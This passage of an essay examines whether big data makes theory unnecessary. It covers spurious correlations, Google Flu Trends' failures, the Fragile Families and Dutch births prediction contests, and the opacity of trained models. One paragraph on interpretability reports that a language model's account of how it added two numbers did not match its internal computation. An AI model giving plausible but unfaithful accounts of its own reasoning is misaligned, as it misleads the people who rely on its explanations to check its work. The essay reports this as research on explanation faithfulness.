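Anderson treats coincidence as the main danger in relying on correlations, and larger datasets as the solution. Whether a larger dataset helps depends on how it grows, because adding variables can produce more coincidental correlations. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 unrelated variables, such as columns of random numbers. These form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. In the usual 5 per cent test, a correlation passes if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time, so about 24,975 pairs will pass. With 10,000 variables, there would be nearly 50 million pairs and about 2.5 million false findings.

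Adding people to the dataset, unlike adding facts about each person, makes the false correlations weaker, although the share of false findings stays at 5 per cent. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to pass the test. With a million people, .002 is enough, and few researchers would mistake that for an important connection. Chance correlations are a serious hazard when researchers publish after a single search, but they can manage it by setting a stricter threshold or running an out-of-sample test, which checks a finding against cases not used in the search. Only about 1,249 of the 24,975 false findings would pass a second time, and about 62 a third time.

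*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) makes the stronger argument that large datasets *must* contain accidental patterns. It relies on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order is unavoidable. The classic example is that any party of six includes either three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Any guest, say Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows Bob, Carla and Dev, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with Ann, or all three are strangers to one another. If she is instead a stranger to all three, the same reasoning applies with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

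Strings of digits also contain unavoidable patterns if they are long enough. The string 01100110 has no three evenly spaced positions with the same digit, but adding either a 0 or a 1 at the end creates them, and every string of nine 0s and 1s contains such a pattern. Longer patterns become unavoidable in longer strings, even those produced by tossing a coin. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious, because nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can shorten them much.

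The mathematics is sound, but that conclusion applies less to real datasets than it seems to. Even on an optimistic conjecture that Calude and Longo cite, it could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ digits, or about 10³⁰, before ten evenly spaced repeats were certain. More importantly, "nearly all" refers to every possible string, and nobody collects data by picking one of those at random. To show how rare compressible strings are, Calude and Longo mention that good compression software shortens files to about 86 per cent of their length on average, and that a random string of 2,048 digits has a chance of less than 10⁻⁸² of shrinking that much. But ordinary files do shrink, so the same figures show that ordinary files are not random. Phone records, which have daily and weekly rhythms, are not random either.

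Calude and Longo object to letting data mining replace the rest of science, not to data mining itself. Their objection does not depend on the claim that most correlations are spurious.

### Prediction and intervention

A correlation can be real and still mislead people who act on it. In *The End of Theory?*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that enough data can rule out chance but will not show what causes what. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle, or perhaps people in poor health are weaker and also dislike spinach. Spinach might even be bad for them, and then advice to eat more of it would do harm.

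Calude and Longo cite a 1992 University of Illinois survey of 56,000 students that found those who drank more had lower grades. Alcohol may have damaged their work, or students already struggling may have drunk to forget it. Suppose, for example, that drinking has no effect on results and that 500 of 1,000 students are struggling. Of these, 80 per cent drink heavily and 60 per cent will fail. Of the other 500, 20 per cent drink heavily and 10 per cent will fail.

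Of the 500 heavy drinkers, 240 of the 400 who are struggling and 10 of the other 100 will fail, which makes 250. Of the 500 other students, 60 + 40 = 100 will fail. Heavy drinkers therefore fail at a rate of 50 per cent and the rest at 20 per cent, so drinking is a good predictor of failure, and the university could use it to find students who need help. But if the university banned alcohol, 350 students would still fail. Statisticians write P(fail | drinks) for the probability of failure among students who drink, and P(fail | do(drinks)) for the probability if someone made every student drink. The first is .50 and the second is .35. Records of another million students would give a more exact figure for the first but would not show the second.

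Internet companies constantly run experiments to find causal effects, showing two versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen users and counting the clicks. This is causal analysis, which Anderson says Google's approach doesn't require. But a company can learn from such an experiment that one version works better without learning why, which limits what interpretive researchers can take from Felten's argument.

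Reasons matter more when nobody can run the experiment, or when someone wants to know whether a result from one place will hold in another. Students who drink to forget their grades would probably react to a ban differently from students who drink because their friends do. Asking students why they drink is an easy way to begin telling the two groups apart.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a prominent real-world test of these ideas. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate influenza levels in the United States from web searches. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already reported the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, but its reports lagged by one to two weeks. Google could produce an estimate in about a day.

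Its engineers took the 50 million most common search queries and calculated what share of all searches each one made up, week by week. They then tested every query separately to see how well it tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the queries and combined the best ones, stopping at 45 because that number gave the best fit. The final model had a single explanatory variable, the combined share of searches Q, which it related to the share of doctor visits V:

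logit(V) = α · logit(Q) + error

Here logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the engineers estimated α from 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. For 42 later weeks that they had held back from the fitting, the model's estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at .97 on average.

The selection did not require explaining why people searched, so the method came close to what Anderson recommended. But its designers did not share his conclusions. They said from the start that it could not replace ordinary surveillance and that a panic or a drug recall might cause false alarms.

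The dataset had 50 million candidate queries but only 1,152 observations of influenza. Searches for high school basketball ranked in the top 100, though not among the 45 chosen. They matched the influenza data partly because the basketball and influenza seasons both fall in winter. As long as influenza coincides with winter, a model can predict influenza by detecting winter. In 2009, the H1N1 strain, or swine flu, spread outside the normal season, and Flu Trends missed it completely.

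Google revised the model that year, but Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, reported that its estimates drifted further from the CDC's figures. David Lazer, who led the field's founding article, had checked the estimates with three colleagues. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They overshot by more than 50 per cent in the 2011–12 season and were more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year had an average error about a third smaller than Flu Trends did. Combining the projection with Flu Trends cut the error by about half.

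Lazer argued that Google had assumed a constant relationship between searches and influenza while the search engine was changing. Google reported in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever". Someone who clicks on a suggested search about influenza treatments may not be ill, but the log contains the same words a patient would have typed. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published its 45 queries and Lazer's team had to work with similar ones. Alarming news coverage may also have contributed, but it cannot easily explain two years of overestimates.

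The failure is clearer evidence against Anderson's argument than for interpretive research. Flu Trends had passed an out-of-sample test, but the test covered only weeks before these changes to the search engine. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a 2015 statistical model that combined search data with influenza's seasonal pattern and outperformed every earlier search-based model, including the latest version of Flu Trends. Building it did not require interviews with the people searching. Still, Lazer's team could not explain Flu Trends' errors from search counts alone and had to ask what people were doing when they typed those words.

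### Storms and people

Anderson's forecast has held up well in some fields. Machine translation no longer needs linguists to write grammar rules by hand, and language models translate fluently after learning from text. But statistical translation systems still depended on human understanding, because they learned from documents that people had already translated, much as Google's ranking relied on people who had read a page and thought it worth a link.

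Weather is a better case for him. Calude and Longo quoted a warning that predictions based only on observations soon become problematic in complex systems such as the weather. Traditional forecasting models work from the equations of physics, but newer ones learn patterns from past weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says its learned model can give an extra day of warning.

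Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that up to 6 September 2026 the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, but predicted storms' strength only about as well. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that in October the model predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana.

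Physics still has a role in these forecasts. *WeatherNext 3*, a paper on a newer DeepMind model, explains that the leading learned models were trained only on "analysis" data and inherited any biases in them. These data reconstruct the atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model. The new model also uses satellite data and weather station readings directly, so the dependence on physics-based models is shrinking. Forecasters at the Hurricane Center continue to blend learned and traditional models.

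Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that he was "a little uncomfortable" because he did not know why the model was right. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town can accept not knowing why. Carroll, quoted in Nature Methods' *Defining the Scientific method* (2009), holds that hypotheses "are the whole point" of science because theory is understanding. *For a science of layered mechanisms* similarly objects to "predicting without understanding" in the study of society. Better forecasts will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what science is for. Prediction can also help people who want explanations, and Duncan Watts wants his fellow sociologists to use it to test theirs.

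Even for someone who wants only forecasts, success with storms need not carry over to people. News coverage does not affect a hurricane's path, but news of an influenza outbreak may lead healthy people to search for symptoms. Thousands of past storms are a good guide to the next one because the physics does not change, whereas Google altered its search engine within a few years of building Flu Trends. Meteorologists also agree on what a storm's position is, while researchers dispute whether frequent phone calls amount to friendship. Nobody can steer a hurricane, so a forecast of its path is all that anyone needs. Governments try to change what people do, so they need to know what would happen under policies they have not yet tried.

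These are differences of degree. Commuters and electricity customers have fairly regular habits, and engineers can retrain a model often enough to keep up with slow changes. Researchers therefore have to measure how predictable people are for each kind of outcome, as they did for the lives of individual children in the Fragile Families Challenge.

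## How well individual lives can be predicted, and what interviews added

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers competed to predict how particular American families would be doing when their children were 15, mostly from information collected up to age nine. No team did it well. Sociologists then interviewed some of the families to find out why, which makes it possible to compare what can be learned about the same lives from modelling and from interviews.

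### The Fragile Families Challenge

The competition drew on the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and returned at ages one, three, five, nine and 15. They also questioned teachers and the children, and visited homes to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and observe the neighbourhood. Unlike digital traces, the data came from questions that social scientists had chosen. By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 articles using the data.

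Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran the competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* before outside researchers had seen the age-15 data. They gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, the household's material hardship (such as hunger or trouble paying bills), eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families. The organisers used an eighth of the families for a public leaderboard and kept the results for the remaining three eighths secret until the end. A team could not do well in this out-of-sample test by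 memorising the data, and with so many teams taking part, nobody could blame a poor overall result on one team's method.

The score was R-squared, the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a family's actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the families used to build the model. Suppose four children have GPAs of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and ȳ is 3.0. Guessing 3.0 for every child gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, or 2.5 in total. A model that predicts 2.9 for the first two children and 3.1 for the others has squared errors of 0.81, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.81, or 1.94 in total. Its R-squared is 1 − 1.94/2.5, or about 0.22. A perfect model would score 1, and a model less accurate than guessing the average would score below 0.

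The model in this example barely distinguishes between the children, but only one of the Challenge's six winning scores was higher. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R-squared as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019), by the team that won on those three outcomes, reports that the team's predictions were at most 20 per cent better than guessing the average. The 20 per cent refers to squared errors. An R-squared of 0.19 leaves 81 per cent of the squared error, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical miss shrank by only about 10 per cent.

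The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables picked by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning and thousands of variables, did only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many entries did worse. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were so similar that, for every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams tended to go wrong on the same families, especially those with children whose grades were unusually high or low, and averaging the entries hardly improved the predictions.

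Salganik and colleagues pointed out that social scientists must reconcile these results with the belief that 750 articles had produced understanding. They suggested that the understanding might be poor, that it might be correct but lack a theory of why lives are hard to predict, or that prediction might be the wrong way to measure it.

Most research of this kind compares groups, so the articles can be right even though R-squared is low. Suppose that half of the children have an average GPA of 2.7 and the other half 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.65 within each half. Knowing which half a child belongs to gives an R-squared of only about 0.05, although the difference is real and a school might want to act on it. The Challenge gives much more reason to doubt claims about what will happen to a particular child. Salganik and colleagues therefore advised child-protection agencies and courts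 to check, before using a complex model, whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and better than a simple one.

### Interviews with 40 families

Salganik said in Princeton University's *The Book of Life* that he could accept inaccurate predictions "if we could explain why". The entries identified the children whose grades were surprising but could not explain why, because the teams had no data on the children's lives after age nine except the outcomes.

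Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They focused on GPA and used the winning algorithm's errors to choose whom to interview. Their 2023 preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, gives the details. In each of three cities, they divided the children whose results the organisers had kept secret into three groups by predicted GPA. From each group they picked the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others at random from different parts of the range, which gave a list of 45 families. The interviewers worked in pairs. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, while the other did and asked further questions at the end.

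One of the children was Bella (a pseudonym), whose parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs. The algorithm predicted that her GPA at 15 would be 3.06, but it was 1.50. After the survey at age nine, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. Bella got into fights, struggled in class and eventually dropped out of school.

Lundberg and colleagues used a standard formula to separate errors like this one from errors that a better algorithm could avoid. They call two children "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every recorded variable. An algorithm has to make the same prediction for both, and the best it can do is to predict the average for all such children. The expected squared error then has two parts:

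E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded about the child, f̂(X) is the algorithm's prediction, and E stands for an average. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among children with the same X. The second is learning error, which comes from the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average for those children. Suppose two such children have GPAs of 2.0 and 4.0, and the algorithm predicts 3.2 for both. The squared errors are 1.44 and 0.64, which average 1.04. Irreducible error accounts for 1.00 of this, because even predicting the true average of 3.0 would miss each child's GPA by a full point. The other 0.04 is learning error.

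Bella's case illustrates irreducible error, because her father died after the last survey the algorithm could use. Irreducible error can also come from things a survey could have recorded but did not. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

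Hennessey's case is more relevant to the dispute over interpretation. At nine, she said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the interview, she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm predicted a GPA of 2.71, but hers was 1.25. It could not distinguish her relationship with her mother from that of any other child who gave the same answer, just as a count of pager messages could not distinguish a frightened "Call me" from an ordinary one. A more detailed question might have captured the difference, so her case does not show that surveys cannot capture such a relationship.

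One family's case cannot demonstrate learning error, because one child's grades do not reveal the average for all children with the same recorded data. Lundberg and colleagues instead base their argument for it on the number of variables. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, but the algorithm would still have to estimate 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children.

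Adding survey questions does not easily solve the problem, as one boy's story shows. His family's landlord took an interest in them and built a gym in the basement so the boy could pursue his passion for fitness. Asking about helpful landlords might reduce irreducible error a little. But few families have such a landlord, so an algorithm would have hardly any cases to learn from, and learning error might rise. Lundberg told Nautilus, for its article *The unpredictability of life*, that algorithms with too many variables can learn the wrong pattern.

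Statisticians had used the formula long before the interviews, which gave examples of what it describes. In the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues also found no small set of missing questions that they thought would have made the predictions much better. More modelling of the existing variables could not have established this, because the relevant facts were not in the data.

The interviews did not establish causes, however. Lundberg and colleagues write only that events like the death of Bella's father "may have caused" the unexpected grades. Bella and her mother told their story knowing how it had turned out, and other children lose a parent without failing at school. The four children named in the article all had grades far from the predictions, so we cannot tell from their stories how many of the well-predicted children had been through something similar. Charles's case is slightly stronger,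 though it is still a single before-and-after comparison. He attended an online school, and his GPA was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 in a term when he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His mother then said "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered.

A researcher could check these stories, as Weber advised, by asking every family whether a parent had died since the age-nine survey and seeing how much the answers improved the predictions. Adding this question would change the prediction task, which is the only way to lower what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The word "irreducible" can mislead. Charles's low grades were unpredictable from what researchers knew when he was nine, but a survey taken during his bad term could have recorded where he did his schoolwork, which might have helped predict them.

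### More records and easier outcomes

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to this pessimism. Denmark keeps detailed registers of its roughly six million residents' health, work, income and addresses. The researchers turned each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of events in an artificial language, with "words" for diagnoses, occupations and income levels. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, first to fill in gaps and put events in order, and then to make predictions. They called the model life2vec and concluded that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

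The main test of life2vec was whether it could predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with what happened and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. This was 11 per cent higher than the comparison methods, which ranged from life tables to other neural networks. Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion better than random guessing, though it was significantly better than a simpler neural network on only two.

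The score of 0.41 is a type of correlation, and squaring it gives a rough equivalent of R-squared. The result is about 0.17, slightly lower than the Challenge's result for GPA. This conversion may understate life2vec's performance, because it ignores the model's confidence in each prediction, and the original score includes a correction for people who emigrated or went missing. But it gives no reason to think that Danish deaths were far more predictable than American grades. Life2vec's task should also have been easier, since medical records bear directly on death and the predictions covered four years rather than six.

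Weiss, Azhir and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger improvement in a conference abstract, *Predicting Mortality in Adults Using Transformers*. Their transformer predicted which participants in a long-running American survey would die before the next round, with an average precision of 0.900, against 0.395 for conventional models. Average precision measures how well a model ranks those who died above those who did not, so it is not comparable with R-squared or life2vec's score. Short-term mortality can also be easy to predict if the sample covers a wide range of ages. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* explains that in most studies of this type, age accounts for most of the predictive power, because older people die sooner. It reports that social and demographic characteristics are poor predictors of how long an individual will live.

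Studying many outcomes in the same families allows a fairer comparison. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, returned to the Fragile Families children and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. On five of the Challenge's outcomes, their results were close to the winning teams'.

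Some of the other outcomes were much easier to predict. R-squared was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. But machine learning was rarely responsible for the high scores. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable, and the median gain in R-squared was 0.01. For household income there was no gain. For height the gain was 0.29 over a regression that used only the child's sex, but the regression also scored 0.62 once they added the child's height percentile at age nine. These outcomes were predictable largely because they change slowly or in regular ways.

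Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the families in the study and are keeping the other half for a final check. They also used standard methods, and say newer ones might do better. Some researchers now write out life histories as text for language models. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found that this makes inconsistent official records easier to use. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to survey data, hoping that its earlier training on other text would make up for the small number of people in such surveys.

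### A contest to predict births

A Dutch competition tested both of these newer approaches against older ones. Using information up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. Some models used a survey in which the outcome was known for 1,382 people. Others were trained on official register data for about four million people.

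The organisers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual new parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, for an F1 of 0.76. Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, an established method. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on written-out life histories each had an F1 of 0.57 on the register data.

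Part of the survey's advantage came from its sample. In the survey, 22 per cent of people had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers, and a higher share makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues matched the shares, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that included the register model's 0.59. When they compared the two models on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error. Even on the more cautious reading, records on four million people gave no better predictions than a survey model trained on fewer than 1,000 people.

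The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64 on the original survey sample, and most of the entries did no better. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answer from two of the leading models, their performance dropped substantially. This counts against Anderson's claim that researchers with enough data need not ask why people act as they do. But it supports asking people about their plans more than it supports thick description, because respondents chose from fixed answers and no interviewer had to interpret what having a child would mean to them.

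### Chance, missing information and sample size

Low accuracy might reflect a limit in social life itself or only a shortage of data. The Dutch results make it unlikely that small training samples are the main cause, at least for births. The best register model scored 0.50 with a training sample as small as the survey's. Training on four million people added only 0.09, and the gains became marginal after about 100,000. The evidence on surveys is weaker. Sivak and colleagues could expand the survey's training sample only to 1,688 people. The improvement was already slowing by then, but that does not show what a survey of 100,000 would achieve. The Challenge's training data covered only 2,121 families, so a larger sample might have helped there too.

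Missing information explains more of the prediction error. The question about intentions shows how much one good variable can add, and Hennessey's and Lola's stories suggest what other surveys overlook. In the Netherlands, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model also helped, raising its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, intentions and luck decided who had a child. Luck determined how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model given every factor except luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey, depending mainly on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so the simulated luck would account for very roughly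 a quarter to three fifths of its shortfall from a perfect score.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because better medical data might make some of this luck predictable, and the simulation leaves out redundancies, separations and changes of mind, which are also partly matters of chance. It also measures luck in biology, so it does not directly show a limit on predicting social life. Bella's case is closer to such a limit, because no survey of a nine-year-old could reliably have revealed that her father would soon die. It is still unknown how often events like that decide a child's grades.

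The evidence therefore fits a mixed explanation better than either simple one. Predictions improve when researchers ask better questions or forecast over a shorter period, and some outcomes, such as income, are already fairly predictable. But people can't always predict their own lives either. Of 337 women in the Dutch survey who had a partner and said they did not expect another child, 12 had one within three years.

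## Why people cannot follow how a trained model decides

When a model predicts well, researchers want to know how, because the answer might tell them something about the people in the data. Often they cannot find out. Many of the most accurate models are opaque, meaning that nobody can trace their outputs to reasons a person can follow. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives the standard account of the problem and distinguishes three causes.

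One cause is secrecy, since a company may hide its algorithm from competitors, or from spammers who could evade a filter if they knew how it worked. Another is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so they would learn little if the company published it. The third is a mismatch between machine learning and human thought. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers together until the errors are small, whereas people reason in a few steps, with concepts that mean something to them. Disclosure can solve the first problem and education the second, but the mismatch would remain, even for the engineers who built the model.

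Burrell was concerned with accountability in automated classification that affects people, such as credit scoring and spam filtering. Someone whose bank refuses a loan has an interest in knowing why. A sociologist who uses a model to sort old speeches makes no such decisions about people, so applying Burrell's paper to computational social science requires a further argument. Secrecy and illiteracy do occur in the field. Google never published the 45 queries behind Flu Trends, and many interpretive researchers cannot check the code of studies they criticise. The mismatch matters if researchers draw conclusions about society from what a model has learned and are likely to get them wrong when they cannot follow the model.

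### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

Burrell demonstrated the mismatch on two models small enough to inspect. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is 64 numbers, one for each pixel of a small image. Between the input and the answer are 25 hidden units, each of which multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number:

h = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

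Here x₁ to x₆₄ are the pixels, w₁ to w₆₄ are the unit's weights, b is a constant, and g maps the total to a fixed range. The network combines the 25 results in a similar way to get a score for each digit, then outputs the digit with the highest score. The hidden units alone have 25 × 64 = 1,600 weights. Training starts them at random values and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error.

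The hidden units in Burrell's digit-recognition network respond to patterns of pixels that match no stroke a person would name. They don't detect the two loops of an 8 or the bar across the top of a 7, which a person might use to explain how the digits differ. When Burrell trained the network again, the units responded to different patterns. Many combinations of weights recognise digits about equally well, and the random starting weights help determine which one training produces. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one unit as a discovery about how digits differ.

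Her spam filter is simpler. It has a list of 1,899 words, each with a weight, and checks which of them an email contains. It adds their weights to a constant, the intercept, and classes the email as spam if the total is high enough. The weight of "our" is 0.500810, that of "click" is 0.464474 and that of "visit" is 0.369730. From these three words, an email with the line "click here to visit our website" gets

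0.500810 + 0.464474 + 0.369730 = 1.335014

Burrell does not give the model's intercept, so we can tell how much the words add to the email's spam score but not whether the model classifies it as spam.

"Nigeria" has a weight of −0.001861, so adding it to the email would lower the total to 1.333153 and make the email look very slightly less like spam. This would seem odd to a reader, because one of the best-known kinds of spam is the "Nigerian" scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a trapped fortune to anyone who helps to move it, and later asks for a fee in advance. Readers recognise these letters by the sad story, the large sum of money, the request for secrecy and the unexplained choice of recipient. Someone who knows what such letters are for would not be fooled if the story were set in another country. The filter can catch a lot of spam even though it contains nothing about what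 the sender is trying to do.

This filter is fully open to inspection, and anyone can check its sums by hand. But the sums do not explain why an email should be distrusted, since containing the word "our" does not make an email suspicious. Even single weights are hard to interpret, because each one depends on the other 1,898. "Nigeria" may have a weight close to zero because the training emails seldom mentioned it, or because other words in the same emails already indicated spam.

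### Accurate models and plausible stories

Word-weight filters are old technology. A current language model would recognise the scam in any setting and explain its verdict in good English, but the explanation might not describe how it reached that verdict. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. According to the summary in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), one internal feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus 50, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

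*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind an output. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, meaning people find it coherent and persuasive. The account of carrying the 1 was plausible but unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

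The best check on faithfulness is to change something inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the feature did what they thought. But checking this single question took a great deal of human work.

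Less demanding methods explain a model from the outside. LIME, for example, repeatedly deletes words from a text, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied six such methods, including LIME, to models trained on data with planted shortcuts, which are irrelevant clues that happen to go with the right answer. Models that behaved better did not necessarily get more plausible explanations, nor did models with more plausible explanations necessarily rely less on the shortcuts. A researcher who picks the model with the most plausible explanation may therefore pick the wrong one.

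In social research, the shortcut may be a real fact about society, which makes it harder to spot. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) cite a 2013 finding that talk of national parks helps to predict an American politician's party. The link may reflect geography, since some states have much more public land than others and parks are not an especially partisan subject.

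Suppose that politicians from states with large parks give 100 speeches, 80 of them by Republicans, and that half of each party's speeches mention parks. Politicians from other states also give 100 speeches, 20 of them by Republicans, and never mention parks. Republicans then give 40 of the 50 speeches that mention parks, or 80 per cent, and 60 of the other 150, or 40 per cent. A classifier could therefore improve its guesses by treating a mention of parks as a sign that the speaker is a Republican. Yet within the park states, Republicans give 80 per cent of the speeches that mention parks and 80 per cent of those that don't, so the parties there mention parks equally often.

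This is harmless if the researcher only wants to sort unsigned speeches by party, but harmful if he goes on to explain what Republicans care about. He could easily write a story about rural voters who love the wilderness. If the model is opaque, he may not even know that it uses parks.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a better model and a more faithful explanation would not solve the problem. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon works, so even with perfect scores on both, researchers would not know whether the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces them. For example, the spam filter's weights and intercept are a completely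 faithful explanation of its decisions, but even if the filter never misclassified an email, we could not learn from them what makes a letter a fraud.

Oh and Jin's argument applies to claims about causes and mechanisms, not to descriptions. If a model reliably uses mentions of parks to predict a speaker's party, a researcher can count the speeches and confirm that Republicans in the data mention parks more often. The researcher needs outside evidence only to explain why.

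### Human judgement and outside evidence

People's judgements are opaque too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked whether the position had mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Šekrst and Geld compare models' accounts of themselves to unreliable human introspection. Interpretive researchers depend heavily on what people say about their reasons, so they can hardly reject a model just because its self-reports are unreliable.

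However, a reason can be good even if it does not accurately describe what went on in someone's head. A reader who calls an email a scam may be wrong about what first made him suspicious, but if he says the stranger wants a fee in advance, other people can check that against the email. They cannot check or dispute the weight a model gives to the word "our" in the same way.

Some philosophers think opacity matters less than it seems. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, not the model's complexity, is what usually limits our understanding. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, so the network can add to their understanding even though they cannot follow it. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs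 on a dating site has no such support. It could be picking up grooming or camera angles, and its accuracy would not rule that out.

Oh and Jin accept a version of this view. They allow that a reliable model can suggest how something *might* work, provided that theory or independent evidence supports the suggestion or someone can test it. They also agree with the philosopher Juan Durán that a model's good record can justify believing its predictions even when no one can explain why they are right. In social research, some of the independent evidence has to come from people who know the setting, as it did when Geiger and Halfaker worked out what Wikipedia's bots were for.

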